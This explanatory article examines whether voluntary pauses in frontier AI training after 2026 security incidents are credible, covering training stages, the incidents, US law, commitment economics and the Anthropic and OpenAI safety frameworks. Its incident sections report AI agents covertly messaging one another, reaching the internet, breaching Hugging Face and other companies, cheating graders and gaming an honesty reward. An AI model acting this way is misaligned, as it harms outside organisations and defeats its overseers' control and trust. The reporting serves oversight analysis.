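# Voluntary pauses in frontier AI training after security incidents: can they be believed without outside enforcement?

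## What a training pause is, and the incidents that led to one

A training pause is a halt or limit on an AI company's work to make its models more capable. The term applies mainly to frontier developers, such as the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, which train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A pause is voluntary when the developer imposes it on itself and can lift it on its own. In the summer of 2026, both companies stopped part of their training for some weeks, without a government order, after their models broke into other organizations' computers during security tests.

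AI companies tend to avoid the word "pause". Axios, in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), noted that they had all settled on the milder "pacing", and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether. A developer that pauses one kind of work may continue several others, so what an announcement means depends on which part of the process it covers.

### How a frontier model is made

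The first and longest stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of data, most of it text. Pretraining produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. During pretraining, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that it can return to an earlier point if something goes wrong.

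Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, a grader scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Each task has its own environment, typically a virtual computer with some tools, a problem and a way of scoring the answer. A model only takes in data during pretraining, but in RL it often runs commands on real machines, so developers put it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it from reaching other systems. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes a characteristic fault of RL that researchers call reward hacking, in which a model learns to collect the reward in a way its trainers did not intend, for instance by cheating.

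Evaluation overlaps with training, since developers test early checkpoints as well as finished models. A common cybersecurity test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Testers usually switch off the public product's safeguards to find out the most the model can do. Meanwhile, the developer's own staff start using the model. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, so an unreleased model may already be speeding up work on its successor. Release comes last, often to selected partners before the public.

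### What a developer can stop

Delaying a planned run is the least wasteful choice because the developer discards no finished work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on November 30, 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, in a post reproduced in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Interrupting a run in progress is more disruptive. OpenAI did both in August, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It stopped reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and it kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer.

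A developer can also take narrower measures, such as withdrawing the risky environments from a training run and continuing to train on the rest. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it did this for several weeks. Another option is to cut off tools, as OpenAI did right after its incident when it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. Because much RL now consists of models using tools, such a rule can interrupt a good deal of training even if nobody calls it a pause.

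A developer can also suspend testing by outside parties, as Anthropic did with cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. This closes one of the models' routes to the internet, but it doesn't slow capability growth, and meanwhile the developer learns less about what its model can do. Another option is to take a single model out of use. OpenAI (2026) deactivated and encrypted the research prototype behind its July incident and restricted researchers' access to it, but left its other models untouched.

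A delayed release differs from a training pause because the developer can keep training and using the model while the public waits. Reports can easily confuse the two. When OpenAI slowed its Astra model in August, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported a White House official's remark about a plan to delay the release, but also described a pause in development. A slower schedule is a third case, in which training continues with smaller runs or more checks between steps. OpenAI said that over the summer it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", which could mean a full stop in one place and a postponement in another.

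A rollback returns the model to an earlier checkpoint. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that its Mythos Preview model, partway through RL, was writing notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned and adding excessive disclaimers to game a reward for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behavior. A pause alone would have stopped the model from learning more but left the behavior in place. In April Anthropic also froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them. Training can continue during such a freeze, which restricts only what goes into it.

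### The incidents of July and August 2026

The incidents behind the summer's halts all came to light in cybersecurity tests. The largest involved Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, and it began in training. In May and June, OpenAI was running reinforcement learning on several research models that it did not plan to release. Copies of a model that were supposed to work separately found that they could leave one another notes in a shared internal service, and some used the same service to get onto the internet. An internal team noticed both in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation under way did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On July 4, the models'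 activity crashed the service. Staff repaired it, closed a known security hole and restarted the tests, but the people in charge of the repair did not yet know what the notes were for.

The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. By July 8, agents stuck on such tasks had found a new way to exchange messages, and they began looking for answers elsewhere. Within days they had entered an application on the cloud platform Modal and then Hugging Face's own servers, where they took credentials and a limited amount of private data. They then gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring caught the activity on July 19, and the company disclosed its role on July 21, five days after Hugging Face made the intrusion public. Most of the agents had long since found the right answer by cheating, but they kept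 going because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they got it.

The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its past test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on July 30, reports that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations in six of those runs. The models did not need to break out of a sandbox because a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner had left an internet connection open, though their instructions ruled out internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 placed a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so it was available. An internal research model broke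 into a third company's application and stopped once it concluded that the company was real. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed.

On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so no sandbox had failed. It found no resulting harm, though it judged that several cases came close to causing harm. Mythos 5 accounted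 for 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are weak evidence of how often either model would behave this way.

### When an incident is a reason to stop training

The term "security incident" covers events that have little in common. In some, outsiders steal a model or gain access to it. In April 2026, a small group in a private online forum got into Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced a limited test release, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Stopping training does not recover a stolen copy, and it gives whoever holds the copy time to catch up. The argument for a pause is that it limits what a second theft could take. If intruders may still be inside the developer's training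 systems, each further week of training gives them a more valuable model to steal. That argument is weak if the leak came through a partner's login, far from the training cluster.

In the July incidents, the models themselves reached systems that were off limits. The case for stopping is stronger here for two reasons. First, RL runs models in sandboxes much like those used in tests, so a known leak exposes outsiders for as long as the runs continue. This reason no longer applies once engineers repair the sandbox. Second, training may be producing the behaviour, in which case more training may strengthen it and better sandboxes may only hide it.

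The evidence is mixed on whether training caused the July incidents. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more frequent during one training run that fed into the model responsible, and that training then rewarded them. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real RL environments that it knew to be open to cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's production models did nothing as severe in the same simulations. This shows that bad environments can produce such behaviour, but not that they caused the July incidents, since Anthropic picked the 80 for their defects.

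Other findings weaken the case for a halt. When OpenAI later tested how readily a model would attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, the tendency fell more than a hundredfold under the instructions and controls of its public product, so most of the danger could be removed without changing training. Anthropic at first considered its three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. It withdrew that view in the later assessment because Mythos 5 usually carried on even when researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the targets were real. Yet the same investigation found no single cause in training for the model's habit of explaining away evidence, and the habit did not become more common as RL went on. A developer that stopped all RL because of these results would be acting on a reasonable suspicion, without knowing whether RL was the cause.

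Near-misses, events that could have become security incidents but were stopped or did no harm, are the hardest to judge. In August Anthropic reported several flaws in its sandboxes that models had used without compromising anything outside. Such events can warn a company before harm occurs, and OpenAI has conceded that some signals before the Hugging Face break-in should have led to an earlier response. But near-misses are common, and a company that halted all training after each one would train very little. The sensible response is usually to stop the affected run at once and find out whether the flaw extends further. The law offers little guidance. The California and New York statutes on frontier AI generally define a critical safety incident by actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, though they also cover some cases of models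 deceiving their developers.

### Why no authority could order a pause

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and in 2026 no American statute gave any agency clear power to make a developer stop training. In June the blogger thezvi, in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, quoted Representative Lori Trahan's complaint that no federal agency had clear authority to step in when something went wrong. That order, Executive Order 14409 of June 2, set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government early access to their most capable models. Under its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the arrangement cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing of the development or release of AI models. State laws focus on requiring companies to publish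 and follow safety frameworks, which are their own policies linking a model's capabilities to required safeguards. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes this pattern as an emerging consensus.

Anthropic had already learned that the government could restrict its models. Ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone, and global access to Fable 5 returned only after nineteen days, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The order restricted who could use finished models but did not forbid Anthropic to train the next one. By October the administration was running what Conner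 (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called a de facto licensing system. Its rules were unpublished, and it too applied to models being prepared for release.

Officials may yet try to stretch such tools. Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* cites a member of the White House's superintelligence task force who expected to use export controls again against companies that did not cooperate. It also mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Such an investigation examines what a company has already done, and a power to stop training existed only in proposals. In July, citing the Hugging Face incident, members of both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of catastrophic harm (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets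 DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). Kyler (2026), in *Legislation to control AI is promising*, lists it alongside a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would suspend advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safeguards. By December 4 there were three further bills that Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, considered serious. Each would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. Congress had passed none of these bills.

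## What makes a promise to stop believable

With no agency able to order a halt, outsiders have to judge a developer's promise to stop by its incentives and by whatever it lets them see. Credibility is the probability a well-informed outsider would assign to the developer keeping its promise. It differs from honesty because a company may make a sincere promise and later have strong reasons to break it, or make a cynical one and keep it because breaking it would do the company too much harm.

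To believe a promise to pause, an outsider has to believe that the developer will stop when the trigger occurs (the event or finding that its own rule names as a reason to pause), that it has really stopped when it says so, and that it will stay stopped until it has dealt with the danger. If the outsider gives each of these an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

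Companies have answered these questions with very different precision. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts from its model-monitoring system is false. That is a fairly exact answer to whether it will stop, at least for a single run. Anthropic, which has delayed pretraining until January, is vaguer about when the delay will end. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes an even vaguer remark by Amodei from the same essay. He believes that safe AI is possible, and if the company ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". He does not say there what finding would settle the matter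 or who would decide.

### Plans that are best to announce and later best to break

Economists have a precise account of how a sincere promise can fail. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. If people believed this, they would stay away. But they can foresee that the government will find dams worth building once there are houses to protect, so they build the houses, and the government then builds the dams. The promise fails even though the government has not misjudged the facts or changed its goals, because refusing to build dams is its best policy only until the houses are there.

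In their two-period version, S measures how well things turn out, π₁ and π₂ are the policymaker's actions in each period, and x₁ and x₂ are other people's decisions. People choose x₁ partly according to what they expect π₂ to be. A policy is "consistent" if the policymaker's choice in each period is the best one available, given what has already happened. By the second period x₁ is in the past, so a consistent policymaker ignores the effect that π₂ had on it through people's expectations. The best overall plan takes account of that effect, which is

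(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁).

The consistent policy is also the best one only if the promise did not influence anyone's earlier decisions, or if those decisions made no difference to the result. The Nobel Prize account of Kydland and Prescott's work in economics (2004) describes this problem of time consistency as the key insight of "Rules Rather than Discretion".

For a training pause, π₂ is the decision to stop when the trigger occurs, and x₁ is what others did because they expected the developer to stop. Safety researchers may have joined the company, customers may have chosen its products, and legislators may have seen less need for a statute. When the trigger occurs, the developer already has most of those benefits but has yet to bear the losses from stopping. In Kydland and Prescott's account, such reversals can happen without short-sightedness, because nothing makes a later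 decision-maker take into account how expecting that decision affected what people did earlier.

The comparison with homeowners has limits. Researchers and customers can leave a company that disappoints them, whereas homeowners cannot easily move their houses. A developer may also still want to pause when the time comes, because an accident would hurt it too. The economic historian Douglass North, in *Institutions and Credible Commitment*, uses a distinction by the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle that applies here. A commitment is credible in the motivational sense if the person who made it still wants to honour it when the time comes. It is credible in the imperative sense if that person cannot do otherwise, as when Ulysses had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens.

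A developer that writes its own pause rule can usually rewrite it, so the rule alone does not bind the developer. Douglass North and Barry Weingast made the same point about English kings. PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments* summarizes their argument that the same rules have quite different effects depending on whether a ruler can readily revise them. Without outside enforcement, a pause depends on the developer continuing to want it or on some arrangement that removes the developer's power to decide.

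### Cheap talk and costly signals

An announcement is easy to make. Game theorists call costless, non-binding and unverifiable messages "cheap talk", but they do not regard all such messages as worthless. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two tests for a statement about what the speaker intends to do. The statement is self-signaling if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if, once others believe it, the speaker has a reason to carry it out. When two friends are choosing a restaurant, "I'm off to Eatery 2" passes both tests, because neither gains by misleading the other.

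A promise to work hard on a joint project is not always believable. In Farrell and Rabin's example, two partners get 7 each if both make a high effort and 6 each if neither does. If only one does, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. Each partner does better with low effort whatever the other does, so being believed gives neither of them a reason to keep a promise of high effort. Each would also like the other to believe that promise whether or not it is true.

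An announcement that training has stopped may be weak evidence, because the developer would like regulators, staff and customers to believe it whether or not it is true. Being believed may even make cheating easier, since people who think training has stopped have less reason to look for it. But the developer's interests sometimes match the public's. A company that suspects intruders in its training cluster wants them out as much as anyone does, so its claim to have shut the cluster down needs little support. Farrell and Rabin observe that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts. An announcement is weakest as evidence when the developer has much to gain by continuing to train and outsiders would suffer most of the harm.

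A promise can be more believable when the party making it gives something up or stands to lose by breaking it. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguishes two ways a government can show that it is serious. It can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops, or tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it backs down, for instance because voters would punish it. In his model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely. Fearon noted that real governments do not always behave this way, and he treated the exceptions as a puzzle.

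The distinction matters for a pause because the two kinds of cost affect different decisions. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, writes that scholars of international relations had often confused commitment with signaling. Idle computers and reassigned engineers are sunk costs. So is much of OpenAI's new monitoring, which the company estimates at roughly 20% of the inference compute (the computing used to run models) that it monitors. If outsiders can see such spending, it suggests that a company takes the danger seriously. But only costs still to come, not money already spent, can make it more expensive to restart next week.

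Outsiders may also find it hard to tell whether an announcement cost a company anything on balance. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after its stock-market debut, and its shares rose about 7% that morning. Tech Trenches' critical post *Same Song, New Ticker* takes the rise as a sign that investors did not see the six-week delay as a cost. It also concedes that index funds had to buy the stock by that day's close, which makes the rise weak evidence about the delay.

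### Ways to bind oneself

The classic work on binding oneself to future costs is *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), by the economist Thomas Schelling. His central idea is that a person can gain power over others by giving up some of his own freedom to choose. Suppose a man would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If he simply refuses to go higher, the seller has no reason to believe him. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, then paying $17,000 would cost him $22,000 in all. That is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can see that he means his refusal.

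The buyer's bet with the third party is a commitment device, an arrangement that penalizes someone for breaking a promise or makes breaking it impossible. It works only if the seller knows about it and nobody can cancel it. Schelling pointed out that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. His essay concerns bargains, in which one side wants to win concessions from the other, while a pause is a promise meant to reassure. But he also covers promises, and most of his devices apply to them too.

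A developer could back its promise to pause with collateral, much as it would a bet, by placing a large sum with a trustee and forfeiting it if it restarted before an agreed condition was met. The money would have to go to someone with no interest in a quiet settlement. A customer eager for the next model would be a poor choice because it might waive the payment. The developer could also write its pause into contracts with insurers or large customers, giving them a claim for damages if it restarted early. Schelling remarked that companies count the "right" to be sued among their legal privileges, because nobody would lend to a company or sign a contract with it if they could not sue. Such contracts would involve the courts, but by the developer's choice.

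Delegation means handing the decision to someone whose instructions or incentives differ from one's own. Schelling's examples are a buyer's agent who cannot exceed a fixed price and whose board will not meet again for months, and a bank vault with a time lock that not even the manager can open early. For a pause, an outside body could hold the access keys to a training cluster or make the final decision on whether the restart condition had been met. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices. This is weaker than delegation because an assessor that only reports its findings leaves the restart decision with the company.

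A promise to pause training needs some flexibility, since new evidence may show that the danger has passed. In *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, the political scientist Susanne Lohmann asks how an institution can allow flexibility without making its promises easier to break. Her answer relies on audiences that punish broken promises. An outside body could approve an early restart if it had to publish its reasons to people able to judge them.

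Reputation is the easiest device for companies to use. A developer that expects to make many more promises has something to lose by breaking this one. People seem to put great weight on past conduct. In *Central Bank Credibility*, Blinder (1999) surveyed central bankers and economists about how a central bank can make itself believed. Both groups gave high ratings to its track record and low ratings to theoretical devices such as precommitment and incentive contracts. But central banks make visible decisions year after year, and critics can compare the results with the promises, whereas no frontier developer has a comparable record of pauses.

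Schelling argued that a promise puts reputation at stake only if people can see both the original promise and the outcome. He cites a 1950 plan to give larger allotments of Marshall Plan aid to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. The plan was not believable because officials had never fixed the base amounts, so nobody could check afterwards whether they had added or subtracted anything.

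Anthropic's delay has the same weakness. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. But it also found that the company's October 26 share prospectus mentioned the delay as a risk to investors. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the disclosure is better evidence of a postponement than an essay is. Outsiders still can't learn from it when training will start. A company could make a stronger promise by publishing the planned start of a training run before any reason to delay it arose, and then publishing the trigger, scope and restart condition of the pause.

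When two sides expect to deal with each other again, each can have a reason to keep a promise now so that later promises hold. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson 2009) shows this with two linked games. In the first, two players get 30 each if both are friendly and 20 each if both are aggressive, while an aggressive player facing a friendly one gets 50 and leaves the other with nothing. If they play only this game, both will be aggressive. Suppose they then play a second game that gives them 50 each if both are friendly and 20 each if both are aggressive, and neither player can gain by switching alone from either outcome. They can agree in advance to be friendly in the second game only if both were friendly in the first. A player who cheats in the first game then gains 20 but loses 30 in the second, so cheating isn't worthwhile if the player values later payoffs at more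 than two-thirds of immediate ones.

If the second game were a repeat of the first, the agreement would collapse, because both players would be aggressive in the last round whatever had happened earlier, so neither could reward good conduct. A developer is in a similar position if it expects to run out of money or believes that the next model will settle the competition for good. North makes a related point about absolute rulers, who were more tempted to confiscate their subjects' wealth when a fiscal crisis made them think less about the future.

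Schelling suggests making a large promise believable by dividing it into small ones. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does too, both may be tempted to cheat. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither risks more than one small contribution. A developer could likewise pause for two weeks at a time, with the results of a check published at the end of each period.

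### An illustrative calculation

These devices all aim to make keeping a pause cheaper for the developer than breaking it. A simple inequality shows what that requires. The example is illustrative, and its figures are round numbers rather than estimates for any company. Suppose a developer has announced a pause of n weeks and is deciding whether to go on training in secret. It will keep the pause if

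qP + Dh ≥ nV.

The right side is what the developer gains by cheating, where V is the value to the developer of one more week of training. The left side is the costs it avoids by keeping its word. There, q is the chance that someone notices a secret breach, and P is what the developer loses if that happens. D is the accident risk that the pause removes, and h is the part of the harm that the developer would bear.

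Suppose each week of training is worth $100 million to the developer (V) and the pause lasts six weeks (n). Cheating raises the chance of an accident by two percentage points (D), an accident would cost the developer $10 billion (h), and the penalty for being caught is $1 billion (P). Cheating then gains the developer $600 million but adds an expected accident cost of $200 million. To deter it, the expected penalty must cover the remaining $400 million, so the probability of detection (q) must be at least 0.4. If the pause lasts 12 weeks instead, the expected penalty must cover $1 billion and q must be 1. For longer pauses, even certain detection would not deter cheating.

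| Case | Gain from cheating (nV) | Expected accident cost (Dh) | Lowest q that keeps the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | $600 million | $200 million | 0.4 |
| 12 weeks | $1.2 billion | $200 million | 1 |
| 12 weeks, removing twice the risk | $1.2 billion | $400 million | 0.8 |
| Six weeks, outsiders bear all the harm | $600 million | 0 | 0.6 |
| 12 weeks, outsiders bear all the harm | $1.2 billion | 0 | None is enough |

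A longer breach is also easier to notice, but not by enough to make the 12-week pause believable. If outsiders had an independent 8% chance of noticing each week, their chance of noticing would be about 40% over six weeks and only about 63% over 12. A larger penalty helps more. If the developer posted a $1 billion bond that it would forfeit if the breach were discovered, P would double, and the q needed for six weeks would fall from 0.4 to 0.2.

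When outsiders bear nearly all of the harm, h is close to zero and the accident risk barely affects the developer's decision. Suppose that an accident would do $100 billion of damage. Removing two percentage points of risk is then worth $2 billion to society, far more than the $600 million that six weeks of training are worth to the developer. Yet the developer keeps the pause only if q is at least 0.6, and raising D from two points to 20 would not change this threshold. The break-in at Hugging Face fits this pattern only in part, because the models also took over one of OpenAI's own clusters. A developer has more reason to keep its promise when an accident would mainly harm its own systems than when it would mainly harm outsiders.

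A developer could instead restart early and openly. Detection would then be certain, but the public may punish a change of mind much less than a lie. Call this smaller penalty R. Suppose that halfway through the six-week pause, the developer could gain $300 million by restarting, while waiting out the last three weeks would remove one more percentage point of risk, worth $100 million to the developer. It will wait only if R is at least $200 million. If R were $50 million, it would restart, and better monitoring would not stop it, since q applies only to secret breaches.

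The size of R depends largely on how the developer worded its restart condition. Schelling observed that people who want to back out of a commitment look for a reinterpretation others will accept, and that any visible loophole weakens the commitment from the start. If the condition is that the company must be satisfied with its own safety work, nobody outside can show that a restart came too soon, and R may be close to zero. With these figures, the rest of the pause would then hold only if each remaining week removed at least one percentage point of risk. Schelling advised tying threats to visible acts and leaving as little room as possible for judgment. For a pause, this favours conditions such as passing an outside test or repairing a list of named faults. However, a company can meet a fixed condition without removing a danger that was overlooked when the condition was written.

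### What the calculation leaves out

The inequality applies only after the developer announces a pause, so it does not cover whether the developer will admit that the trigger has occurred. A developer can avoid announcing a pause by not investigating a near-miss, or by deciding that an event falls just outside its rule, and outsiders then have no broken promise to point to.

It also treats V as a fixed weekly sum, but V may rise during a pause if rivals catch up, and it may be lower than it appears if the pause only postpones income. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during its delay, and Amodei acknowledged that this would make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). That makes the pause less costly for the company and easier to keep, but the pause also slows development less.

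The developer estimates D itself and has a motive to estimate it low. If managers in the six-week example believed, even wrongly, that the pause removed half a percentage point of risk instead of two, the q needed would rise from 0.4 to 0.55. There is also a limit to h. Schelling noted that a contractor with no assets to pay damages may be unable to make a convincing promise. Likewise, a company cannot lose more than it is worth, however much damage its model does to others.

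P, the penalty for breaking a promise, is the least certain figure because it depends on how other people respond. In Myerson's example, the players keep their word only because each expects the other to turn aggressive after a betrayal. Customers who rely on a developer's models may complain about a broken pause but keep paying, in which case P is small even if the broken promise is widely reported.

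The calculation also treats the company as a single, purely selfish decision-maker. Some managers would feel bound by their word even when breaking it would benefit the company. Many employees would also have to know about a secret training run, and any of them might object or talk.

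## The written promises to pause, and how they were changed

Outsiders can more easily hold a developer to its promise to pause if it wrote down what would trigger the pause before anything went wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI both did so in their safety frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, and the Preparedness Framework, first published that December. Both companies tied a pause to what a model can do. Neither Anthropic's text of February 2026 nor OpenAI's of April 2025 lists a security incident as a reason to stop training.

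### Anthropic's pledge and its withdrawal

Anthropic's 2023 policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outran its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. Training could resume once the missing safeguards existed.

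Over the next two years Anthropic kept this pledge but changed the rules around it. Version 2.0, from October 2024, turned the threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help into a "checkpoint". Reaching that threshold had automatically required stricter safeguards, but now it required only more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it no longer thought the stricter safeguards necessary at that level of ability. In May 2025 it amended a footnote to its ASL-3 security standard so that the standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. The amended *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. But a company can meet a narrower security standard sooner, which makes it less likely that it will ever have to pause.

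Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, and withdrew the pledge. The policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The stronger safeguards are mostly in the second group, and of these Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers stop while others go on, the least careful set the pace. Firstpost reports that in a statement to Business Insider the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

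Anthropic still promises to delay development in only two cases. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In the first case, Anthropic has such a model or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, and it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

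Neither case covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the race Anthropic describes. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei wrote in November that a few months often separate the leading American companies. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies, so in practice the February 2026 policy would rarely oblige the company to stop.

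In April, after readers questioned the wording, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, even where the policy doesn't require one. The company would have had that freedom without any policy. It used that freedom in November, when it announced a delay to its next pretraining run. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay, and that the company had raised its own standards for starting the run.

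Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by July 8, its fourth revision in under five months. Some of these changes made the policy stricter. For example, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the company's directors, request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. More changes may follow, since the company's October roadmap includes a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by January 15, 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

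### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025 but kept a written commitment to halt training. It had previously said it would not release any model it rated above "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that under the revision it would release "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The rule on training is in a separate part of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds in each area.

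A model reaches the lower threshold, High, when it significantly adds to existing ways of causing severe harm. It reaches Critical when it creates a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A High model requires safeguards against misuse before release, and a Critical model also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it.

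A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with suitable tools and no human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The instruction for such a model is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security standards.

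That leaves OpenAI almost entirely in control of the restart condition. The framework gives pages of example safeguards for High models and none for Critical ones, so the company would have to write the standard after a model had reached the threshold. Even for the High safeguards, the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" against misuse. It also says the Critical threshold for cybersecurity sounds extremely high.

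OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it did not do so in time. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical capability in its Astra model. On August 18, it announced that it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios reported that most of the text under revision dated from 2023. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, while the old text still applied.

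The rewrite does not seem to have appeared by early December. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on November 18, shows some of its likely contents. OpenAI now uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. That makes a pause the default between stages. For work within a stage, the post describes monitoring and isolation but gives no new threshold for stopping.

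Whether OpenAI kept its promise in August depends on how one reads "halt further development". Fortune (2026) read the framework as a commitment to pause once a model reached the threshold. On August 7, having reached its conclusion about Astra only the night before, OpenAI announced a pause in those activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. If the new requirements counted as the missing Critical standard, work that already met them could continue under the framework almost at once. If they did not, the framework called for a complete halt, which OpenAI did not make. Outsiders cannot settle the question from the text. As Axios noted at the time, the framework did at least lead OpenAI to slow work on a model it wanted to release, six months after Anthropic had dropped its own commitment.

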